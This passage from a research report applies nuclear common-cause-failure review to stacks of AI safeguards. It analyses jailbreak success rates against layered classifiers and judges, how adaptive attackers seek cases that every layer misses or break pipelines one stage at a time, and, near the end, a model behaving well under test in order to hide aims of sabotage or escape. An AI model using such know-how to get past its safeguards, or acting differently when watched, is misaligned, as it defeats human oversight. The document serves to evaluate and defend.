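In the test with identical prompts, two of the safeguards were perfectly correlated because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Their results also always matched those of the unprotected model. Without that comparison, a reviewer might have concluded that the two safeguards shared a blind spot, rather than that neither had any effect.

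A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed against the unprotected model anyway, so the two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.97. The check for unusual characters blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcome much more often.

### Separate results against an assembled test

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked complete stacks of safeguards. When the six safeguards other than the guard model protected Vicuna together, an attack succeeded for 57% of harmful requests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points.

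Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a more careful estimate, counting the requests for which the separate attacks had defeated all six safeguards. This allows for overlap, but it still predicted only 47%. On Llama-2 it predicted 1.3%, but the assembled stack let through 6.3%. All four pairs of safeguards they tested also did worse than estimated when assembled, by about seven to nine percentage points.

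They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which tests of one layer at a time can't reveal. Part of the gap probably has a simpler cause. An attack on the unprotected model succeeded for 74% of requests, but not the same 74% each time. With a correlation of 0.62, two such runs would both succeed for only about 67% of requests. Counting requests that succeeded in both runs would therefore make two safeguards that did nothing seem to reduce the attack success rate from 74% to 67%. One tested pair fits this explanation well. Its two safeguards blocked almost nothing, and the estimated attack success rate for the pair was 65%, but 72% of attacks got through the assembled pair.

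Counting the requests on which separate attacks defeated every layer underestimates how often the full stack can be beaten, which favours the developer, even though it looks more cautious than multiplying the layers' individual failure rates. An attacker facing the real stack can keep trying on requests where one of those separate attacks happened to fail.

Harmless prompts provide better evidence that layers interact, because no attack adds randomness. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. When stacked, they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were selected because models tend to refuse them unnecessarily. A developer who combined the results of the separate tests would have underestimated how often the stack refused harmless prompts.

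These experiments are limited to single questions, not long conversations or agents, and both models are far weaker than current frontier systems. An automatic grader labeled each answer as harmful or not, and its labels sometimes conflicted with each other or with a human reader's. With the human's labels used where available, no pair that excluded the guard model was above the baseline, so the main finding doesn't depend on the grader.

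Repeating the work on a better stack would be harder, because correlations are not very informative for a safeguard that blocks nearly everything and leaves too few misses to compare. This is why the guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero. The method is therefore less useful for strong safeguards, which are the ones developers will mostly want credit for.

### Shared mistakes between developers' models

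Using a second judge from another company did little to reduce the overlap between the two judges' misses. Yang later added a judge from a third developer, DeepSeek, and tested it on two of the three collections. With escalations counted as misses, pairing it with another judge was equivalent to having 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Pairs from the same developer had scored 1.22 to 1.32.

Research on language models outside safeguards also finds that their errors overlap. Yang cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, who found that models from different vendors agree in more than half of the cases where both are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes work by Goel and colleagues, who adjusted for chance agreement and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of AI models to oversee each other.

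If that trend extends to safeguards, a pair of classifier models from different developers could deserve less credit for independence after both companies release better versions, even though each classifier misses less than before. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), a study of 224 programming problems, found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. The two findings concern different tasks and measures of similarity, so neither settles what will happen to classifiers and monitors.

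Nogueira and colleagues scored the overlap between each pair of programs, with 0 meaning the amount expected if the programs were independent and positive scores meaning more. The average was 2.04, and about two-thirds of pairs differed significantly from independence. The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a program must handle. These are the inputs for which a developer would most want a second layer.

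### Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original missile-interception specification to 23 models working through five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test that Knight and Leveson had used. Ron and colleagues then ran all 48 programs on a million random cases.

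At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently. For the students' programs, the ratio was roughly ten. The ratio also depends on how often each program fails, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI-written programs are more diverse than human-written ones. Among AI-written programs in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

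Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those, both programs failed on exactly the same cases, so neither could have caught any of the other's failures. In most of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different coding tools. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, using a circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

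Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

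*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a safeguard stack, because it counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed. The experiment combined AI-written programs with programs people had submitted to an online programming contest before AI coding tools became common. The researchers also discarded the least reliable programs step by step to see how much a second program helped as the average program became more reliable.

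| Pair of programs | Number-sequence task, where the average program fails once in 10,000 cases | Divisibility task, where the average program fails once in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two by people | 168-fold fewer failures | 212-fold |
| Two by AI | 3,345-fold | 119-fold |
| One of each | 6,342-fold | 407-fold |
| Any two, if independent | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

The benefits are large, and a mixed pair did best on both tasks. But on the divisibility task, even the mixed pair achieved less than a hundredth of the improvement that independence would give. Almeida and colleagues advise caution about results at such low failure rates, because a single remaining fault can dominate the average after so much filtering.

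For some groups of programs on the number-sequence task, mixed pairs of human and AI programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On about three-quarters of the test cases, programs written by people failed 43% of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed about 2.5% of the time. This is the favourable situation that Littlewood and Miller described, in which one method is strong where the other is weak. In a third task, the AI programs did badly on almost every case, apparently because many misread a requirement such as the exact format of the output.

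Human reviewers might therefore add more to an AI safeguard than another AI model would, if they judge cases for themselves. The experiment can't show how much more, because reading a suspicious conversation is a very different task from writing a short program.

### An attacker who looks for joint misses

All the nuclear methods, and most of these measurements, assume that cases arrive without regard to the layers' weaknesses, but an adaptive attacker looks for those weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with redundant engineering fails here. An attacker can see what the layers have in common and choose cases that exploit it, so the correlation measured on ordinary cases may no longer apply.

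Yang's results show that a low joint miss rate can give little protection against repeated attempts. The rule layer and the judge jointly missed one harmful action in 80, and the two judges about one in 19. An attacker picking from similar actions at random would need about 80 attempts on average against the first pair and 19 against the second. That difference could matter if the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious attempts, but it hardly matters if attempts are easy and unlimited. An attacker who finds an action that works can also use it again.

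Yang's tests didn't include a real attacker, who would do better than picking at random. A safeguard's strength against one attack also poorly predicts its strength against another. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of a second kind, although the second used about a thirtieth as many attempts. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, researchers have also published attacks that defeat whole pipelines of safeguards.

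The objection rules out multiplying miss rates from ordinary cases. It is weaker against the other half of the nuclear method, in which reviewers assume that all similar blocks fail together and send the most harmful credible signals, because that is already close to what an attacker would try to bring about. The method's next step is too generous, because it gives full credit to a block that the reviewer judges to be diverse. An attacker may be able to construct a case that two very different AI safeguards both miss, even if they seldom miss the same ordinary case.

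### Limiting credit to a class of attacker

One response is to credit a safeguard only against a stated kind of attacker, much as nuclear reviewers already credit a backup for some events and not others. For example, an AI reviewer could credit a classifier against people with no special skill who make fewer than 100 attempts, but not against an organised group with its own researchers. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend something similar when they say that a figure for a stack of safeguards means little without the attacker and protected model used to produce it.

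Attackers are hard to keep in separate classes because, unlike pumps, they can learn from one another. A skilled attacker can publish a method that thousands of unskilled ones then copy, so credit against novices depends on how quickly the developer learns about new methods and blocks them. Each class must also cover more than one way of attacking. A tester who had tried only the first attack on the guard model would have credited it with stopping 97% of attempts, but the second attack, with far fewer attempts, would have shown that figure to be much too high.

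Results from a weak attacker can still provide evidence against independence. If two layers fail together against an unsophisticated attack, a better attacker is unlikely to make them fail separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest treating an estimate of diversity from a weaker attacker as an upper bound.

### Attacking the whole stack

An assembled test answers the objection more directly, because the testers themselves look for cases that every layer misses.

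Comparing tests of different combinations of safeguards can also show what particular layers add. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, adding the guard model to the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks on Vicuna from 57% to 2.3%, so a reviewer could reasonably give the guard model a lot of credit against that attack. The other six deserve almost none, because the guard model alone let through nine of 300 attacks and the complete stack let through seven, a difference that could be chance. They also made the system less useful. The guard model alone left 26% of harmless prompts unanswered, while the complete stack refused 83%.

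However, a test of the assembled safeguards only shows how well they stop the attacks used. On Llama-2, none of 300 attacks got through all seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as finding no successful attack within their budget and don't claim that the true success rate is zero. Even if the 300 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 1% for the same attack, and it wouldn't establish the rate for a better one. They also didn't run their second kind of attack on the assembled stack, so nobody knows whether the six weaker safeguards would have made up for the guard model's poorer performance against it.

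### Layers that don't read the attacker's text

The third reply is to change the stack so that an attacker's text can influence fewer layers. Every safeguard in Yang's study reads the text of the proposed action, so an attacker who writes that text can try to satisfy the rules and the judges at once.

Other designs keep the attacker's text away from the decision. Yang mentions three for AI agents: CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. CaMeL has the agent work through restricted code and checks its permissions before it uses a tool. FIDES tracks which information came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. Progent limits which tools an agent can use and with what settings. If an agent reading email has no permission to send files outside the company, a message that tricks it into trying will still fail, however well the message is worded.

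Such layers are the nearest AI equivalent to the simple hardware backup that British nuclear regulators prefer. They can still fail, for example through an overly broad permission or a flaw in the software that enforces it, and a capable model might find either. They also can't help much with harmful answers in a chat window, because the text itself is the harm and some layer has to read it. For agents, they look like the most promising source of diversity, but Yang found no study of these designs that measured how their failures relate to those of the other layers.

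## What evidence a regulator would need before counting a layer

No AI regulator is known to review safeguard stacks the way nuclear regulators review protection systems. The procedure below combines nuclear practice with evidence on AI safeguards, and no authority is known to have adopted or tried it. It assumes the regulator can demand documents and tests, a power current law doesn't clearly give.

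| Step | What the reviewer decides | What the developer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harmful event and the attacker | Which cases count, and how much risk is acceptable | A threat statement, fixed before testing |
| 2. List the layers and their dependencies | Which measures could stop this event, and what they share | A dependency inventory |
| 3. Group the layers into blocks | Which layers to treat as one | Joint results, case by case |
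| 4. Assume that each block fails whole | What protection is left | Tests with one layer, or one block, removed |
| 5. Ask whether the remaining layers keep risk acceptable | How much credit to give | An assembled red-team test |
| 6. If not, require a different kind of layer or limit the deployment | The conditions of approval | Logs of model versions, and a rule for re-testing after changes |

### Defining the event and the attacker

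A reviewer can credit a layer only against a particular harm. "Misuse" is too broad, but "a person without laboratory training gets usable instructions for making a known pathogen" is specific enough to test. The threat statement should also specify the attacker's skill, budget, number of accounts and number of attempts, and whether one case means a single request, a conversation or a campaign lasting months.

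Developers could easily underestimate what the attacker knows. In their jailbreak study, Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attacker know which safeguard it faced, and they separately reported the one safeguard they lacked the resources to attack this way. A regulator could adopt the same default and require the developer to justify any claim that the attacker won't find out how a layer works.

The reviewer should set the acceptable risk and the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could run five red-team exercises and submit the best one, or choose a pass mark that its stack happens to meet. Yang, for example, recorded how close to independence a rule layer and a language-model judge had to be before collecting new data on the judges. One pair in the earlier data already fell outside the main limit, but Yang kept the limit, and no pair met it.

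### The dependency inventory

For each layer, the inventory should record the base model and its version, the training data, the written policy, the text or signal the layer reads, the servers it runs on, the vendor and the team. It should also cover safeguards for which the developer wants no credit. The NRC expects an application to include a failure analysis of any system left out of the main assessment, because a minor system can interfere with an important one.

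A regulator would need more than an organisation chart to count a layer as independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent checking by technical, managerial and financial separation. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. The paper therefore pairs each kind of dependency with a way to test for it. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, but most of the tests would also apply to safeguards.

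| What two layers may share | Evidence a developer could submit |
|---|---|
| Training data | A disclosure of overlapping sources, and results from harmless marked examples planted in public data |
| Base model | A measure of how often the layers miss the same known cases |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same measure across vendors, and tests that hide which model wrote the text |
| Tools and instructions | A configuration audit, and planted instructions that reveal which layers can be hijacked |
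| Method of checking | A map of the harms that each fixed rule covers |
| Standard they check against | A review of the policy by the people responsible for it |

Suppliers hold some of this information. A developer that rents a classifier may not know which base model it was built on, and the vendor may refuse to say. ONR expects plant operators to define what must differ between two systems before they approach suppliers, and to show, where practicable, that safety components don't come from the same subcontractor. An AI developer could likewise require by contract that a classifier not be derived from the developer's own base model. If nobody can establish where a layer came from, the reviewer should assume that it shares its origins with the others.

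### Joint results and blocks

Layers that share a model, training data, a policy or an input start in the same block. The developer can then regain some credit by providing joint results, in a table with one row for each harmful test case and one column for each layer's verdict. The table must include verdicts from layers that would normally never see the case because an earlier layer had stopped it. Every layer must receive the same input.

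*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a simple summary of such results, the coincident-failure ratio. Adapted to two safeguards, it is:

coincident-failure ratio = second layer's miss rate on cases the first missed ÷ second layer's miss rate on all cases

A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent, and a higher ratio means the layers tend to fail together. In Yang's data, with escalations counted as catches, the ratio was about 0.9 for the rule layer paired with one judge and 4.7 for two judges. The 0.9 figure is based on only seven joint misses, so a reviewer should look at the range of ratios the data allow and base credit on the highest.

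This is more generous than American nuclear practice, which gives similar blocks no credit for backing each other up. The difference seems justified because a developer can run thousands of harmful requests through two classifiers and count how many get past both. Good joint results should lower the block's estimated miss rate, but the block should still count as a single unit in the next step, because a new attack or a faulty update could defeat every layer in it.

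### Assuming that a block has failed

The reviewer now supposes that one block stops working completely and asks what protects the public until the developer notices and repairs it. The reviewer should assume that staff see no warning, because a failed block may mislead them. For example, a monitor that has stopped detecting anything looks much like one with nothing to report.

The supporting evidence is a red-team test with that block switched off. Tests with single layers switched off are also useful, because attackers can defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe how McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

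The remaining layers have to keep risk acceptable only while the failure lasts. Weaker protection may therefore be enough for a slow harm, but not for one that takes an afternoon.

Planned outages need the same treatment. If equipment is out of service and the remaining equipment no longer meets the reliability criteria, ONR expects the operator to put the plant into a safe state and to restore or replace the equipment within a suitable period. A developer could state in advance which features it will turn off when a classifier is unavailable.

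### The assembled test

Red-teamers then attack the whole stack, using the versions and settings that the public will get. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues sensibly requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than the attackers in the threat statement, earn large sums for successful attacks, and own no shares in the developer. The developer also shouldn't train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the patching it does in normal operation, or the safeguards will become good at stopping that team in particular.

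If the stack fails, the developer can add a different kind of layer, such as a permission system that doesn't read the attacker's text. It can instead limit deployment by offering the risky capability only to verified users, removing the model's access to certain tools, or delaying the release. The limit has to fit the threat. A cap on attempts per account, for example, achieves little if attackers can easily open new accounts.

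### Version logs and re-testing

Test results apply to particular versions of the models, so the developer must log which version answered each test case. The name in a configuration file isn't enough evidence of this. Yang requested one judge under the name "deepseek-chat", and a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 requests. Another judge's version changed during the tests, and the unrequested version judged 79% of the harmful cases in the collection about cloud systems but only 32% of those in the project's own benchmark. An average across all the cases could therefore hide a version change in the part of the tests where it mattered most.

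The log should also include the instructions and settings. One of Yang's judges missed 48 of 560 harmful actions in one collection and 72 in another, although the recorded version was the same. A second judge raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions the first time and 76 the next. The way the cases reached the judges had changed between collections, and that alone may have caused the differences.

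A re-testing rule states what the developer must repeat after each kind of change. One version might be:

- After any update to a classifier, its instructions or its threshold, rerun the joint results on a fixed set of cases and a fresh one.
- After a change to the protected model, the written policy or the base model of any layer, repeat the assembled test as well.
- After a serious jailbreak becomes public, test it against every layer within days.
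- Every few months, repeat the assembled test even if nothing has changed.

The last item is there because attackers improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that sophisticated adversaries continue to find ways past defences. Nuclear regulators also use both kinds of trigger. British licences require operators to control modifications, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's policy is for operators to review every safety case at least every ten years, though that interval would be far too long for AI.

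### Scoring escalation to a human

The outcome of a review can depend on whether an escalation to a human counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges allowed 8 of the 560 harmful actions and escalated another 47. Counting every escalation as a catch made it the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but counting every escalation as a miss raised that rate to 9.8%, which was ordinary. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

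A reviewer should count escalations as misses until the developer shows what the human reviewers do with them. After that, the score can reflect their performance:

misses = cases the layer allowed + escalated cases that people failed to stop in time

If tests showed that human reviewers stopped 80% of the 47 escalated actions, about nine would still go ahead, bringing the total to 17 misses, or 3.1%. The 80% is only an illustration, because Yang had no human reviewers.

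The NRC's conditions for crediting a reactor operator suggest what the developer should have to show. The operator must have enough time, and the plant must have demonstrated that the action is both feasible and reliable. The equipment the operator uses must be unlikely to suffer the same failure as the automatic system, so the manual control should connect at a point beyond the equipment that might have failed. For an AI safeguard, that means:

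- the system holds the action until the reviewer decides;
- the reviewer sees the original text, not just the monitor's summary of it;
- the reviewer's stop command works even if the monitor doesn't;
- the developer has tested reviewers at their real workload, with harmful cases mixed into the usual false alarms.

Who is asked to approve an action also matters. Asking the account holder is a reasonable safeguard when an agent is about to delete a company's database by mistake, but it achieves nothing when the account holder is the attacker, so that escalation counts as a miss.

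### A worked credit calculation

Suppose a stack contains refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, each of which misses 5% of harmful cases when tested alone. The stack also has account controls, which are identity checks that work without alerts from the classifiers, so they form a separate block. They miss 30% of the cases that get past the other three layers.

The developer then runs a joint test of 3,000 harmful attempts, and 12 get past all three model-based layers.

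| Method | Model-based layers miss | Account controls miss | Get past everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four rates | 5% × 5% × 5% = 0.0125% | 30% | 0.00375% |
| Treat the three as one block, without a joint test | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Use the observed joint rate | 12 ÷ 3,000 = 0.4% | 30% | 0.12% |
| Use a 95% upper limit for the block | About 0.65% | 30% | About 0.2% |

Multiplying the layers' miss rates predicts fewer than one joint miss in 3,000 attempts, so observing 12 is strong evidence that the three layers fail together. Treating the layers as one block is too pessimistic, since it assumes that the second and third layers catch nothing the first misses. The joint test justifies nearly eight times more credit than the one-block figure, but the miss rate it supports is still about 50 times higher than the one from multiplication.

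The upper limit allows for a lucky test result. If the block's true miss rate were 0.65%, a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer misses only about 5% of the time. Using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, 0.70%, would give 0.21%, so the answer is roughly 0.2% either way.

This figure treats the account controls' 30% miss rate as known, but the joint test can't establish it, because only 12 cases got past the models to test those controls. If the controls missed four of the 12, the rate would be close to 30%, but with so small a sample the 95% upper limit would be about 61%. It would be simpler to count the cases that got past every layer, which would be four in 3,000, with an upper limit of about 0.3%. Supporting 0.2% would require more attempts, or separate evidence of how the account controls perform on cases that the models tend to miss.

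The figure also does not account for repeated attempts. An attacker with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

Finally, the 0.2% figure applies when every layer is working. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all three models, only the account controls remain, and 30% of harmful cases get through, about 150 times as many. A regulator might accept 0.2% in normal operation and still refuse approval because the developer couldn't detect and repair such a failure quickly enough.

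### How little a clean test can show

A developer may report that a layer missed nothing in n independent trials. If the layer's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 80,000 | 0.00375% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

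The developer in the worked example would therefore need about 80,000 trials without a miss to support the figure it got by multiplying. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Littlewood and colleagues asked for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a rate of one in 1,000.

These limits apply only if the trials are independent and representative. If 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test effectively has only 30 trials. Zero misses would then show only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Getting a representative sample is even harder, because no sample of today's attacks represents next year's.

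After fixing a problem, a developer also needs to test the layer on fresh cases to support a new upper limit on its miss rate. Suppose a developer finds 12 misses in 3,000 cases, patches them, reruns the same cases and reports none. The rerun shows that the patches work, but it can't support a new limit.

Proving independence takes even more data than setting an upper limit on the joint miss rate. With 560 harmful cases, the range of uncertainty was so wide that three of Yang's four pairs of rule layer and judge could not have met the main limit even if the data had shown no association. A regulator would therefore do better to ask for an upper limit on the joint miss rate than for proof of independence.

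A regulator could also cap what a developer may claim, whatever its tests show. ONR's common-cause cut-off does this for nuclear systems. It typically lies between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000, although the guide mixes failures per year with failures per demand. Inspectors should accept a stronger claim for a single system only in exceptional cases. Dung and Mai, citing work by Cappelen and colleagues, give a reason for such a cap in AI. Every safety technique depends on people who write code and machines that can malfunction, so none can be arbitrarily reliable. Nobody has the data to choose a cap for AI safeguards, but a regulator could sensibly start by crediting no block with a lower miss rate than its own tests can support.

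### Practical objections

The most obvious objection to requiring this evidence is its cost. Testing a seven-layer stack with each layer removed in turn would take seven red-team exercises on top of the main one. If the layers were grouped into three blocks, removing one block at a time would take only three, and automated attacks could do much of the remaining testing. A regulator could also require the full review only where failure would be catastrophic, as the NRC does when it matches its scrutiny to a system's importance.

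Part of the work is rewriting the same argument for every model. The Nuclear Energy Institute has drafted a three-tier safety case that would avoid this repetition for reactors. The top tier states the overall objective, the middle tier argues that a standard method of finding common-cause failures works, and each applicant fills in the bottom tier with its own results. An AI regulator could likewise approve a testing method once and then examine only the new evidence for each model. But an error in the shared method would itself be a common-cause failure, because it would affect every developer's safety case.

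Developers will also object that attackers could use a list of cases that defeat every layer. That is a good reason to withhold the list from the public, but not from a regulator. Reviewers could read the cases on the developer's premises, so there would be no second copy to steal. The public could still see a description of the attacker, the number of trials and joint misses, and the date. Outside researchers could not check the details, which is a real loss when so few people understand these systems, so the regulator would need staff who can check them.

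Rapid change is a harder problem. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, and no regulator could review each update. The regulator could instead approve the re-testing rule and a range of permitted changes, then inspect the logs. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so the rule should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last fully tested one. A developer that finds even this too slow could update less often, except when patching newly discovered jailbreaks, because delaying those patches would leave users exposed.

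The strongest objection is that nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. The NRC can compare a calculation with a limit on core damage, but Clymer and colleagues leave the value of their limit, T, open. Without a number, a reviewer can show that 0.2% is a better-supported figure than 0.00375%, but can't say whether 0.2% is good enough. That also depends on the number of attempts. At 0.2%, 10,000 harmful attempts a year would produce about 20 successes, which might be tolerable for minor fraud but would be intolerable for help with a pandemic pathogen.

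That limit is a judgement about what the public should have to bear, so engineers can't supply it. Until someone sets it, the review could still rank stacks, identify where failure probabilities were multiplied without support, and find any single block on which everything depends, but it could not properly end in approval.

AI also lacks the nuclear industry's operating record. The NRC lets good operating experience count in favour of less important systems, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. Regulators can still take the central step in the nuclear approach, which is to assume the common failure and examine its consequences, because this doesn't require a record of how often such failures happen. A record would help most in deciding which causes of failure to look for. Regulators could start one by requiring developers to report each confirmed case that got past every layer,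 along with each layer's output.

### The case for a lighter review

A regulator could skip most of these steps and rely on tests of the assembled stack. The developer would red-team the whole stack before and after release, and restrict access if the results got worse. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes close to this, although it tests account bans separately.

The argument for the assembled test is strong. It measures the protection the public actually gets, while estimates built from separate tests came out too low in every informative comparison that Alotaibi and Ahmed made. It also doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about where one block ends and another begins, reveals less about the design of the safeguards, and is easier to repeat after an update. On the alternative, Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

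As a middle option, Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different methods and then measuring the assembled stack. This would preserve some of the benefit of a dependency analysis without a formal review of blocks.

The lighter review would miss causes of failure that can't be triggered from a user's account. Red-teamers are unlikely to discover that two classifiers depend on the same login service, that a vendor can replace both models overnight, or that one employee can switch off the whole stack. A dependency inventory could reveal all three without any attacks. The assembled test also doesn't show how much protection would remain after such a failure, unless the testers repeat it with a block switched off.

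Test evidence would also be weak where the model itself is the danger. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. They argue that this is reasonable for misuse, because a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices cause large-scale harm. The assumption is much less safe for sabotage of the developer or escape from a training environment, because a model that would do these things would have a reason to behave well during the test.

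A lighter review therefore suits slow forms of misuse, where the developer has time to notice a failure and restrict access. A regulator should still ask for the dependency inventory, the version logs and one test with the strongest block switched off, which together would take far less work than the full review. Harms that take only a few requests, and harms the model might cause by itself, require the full review.
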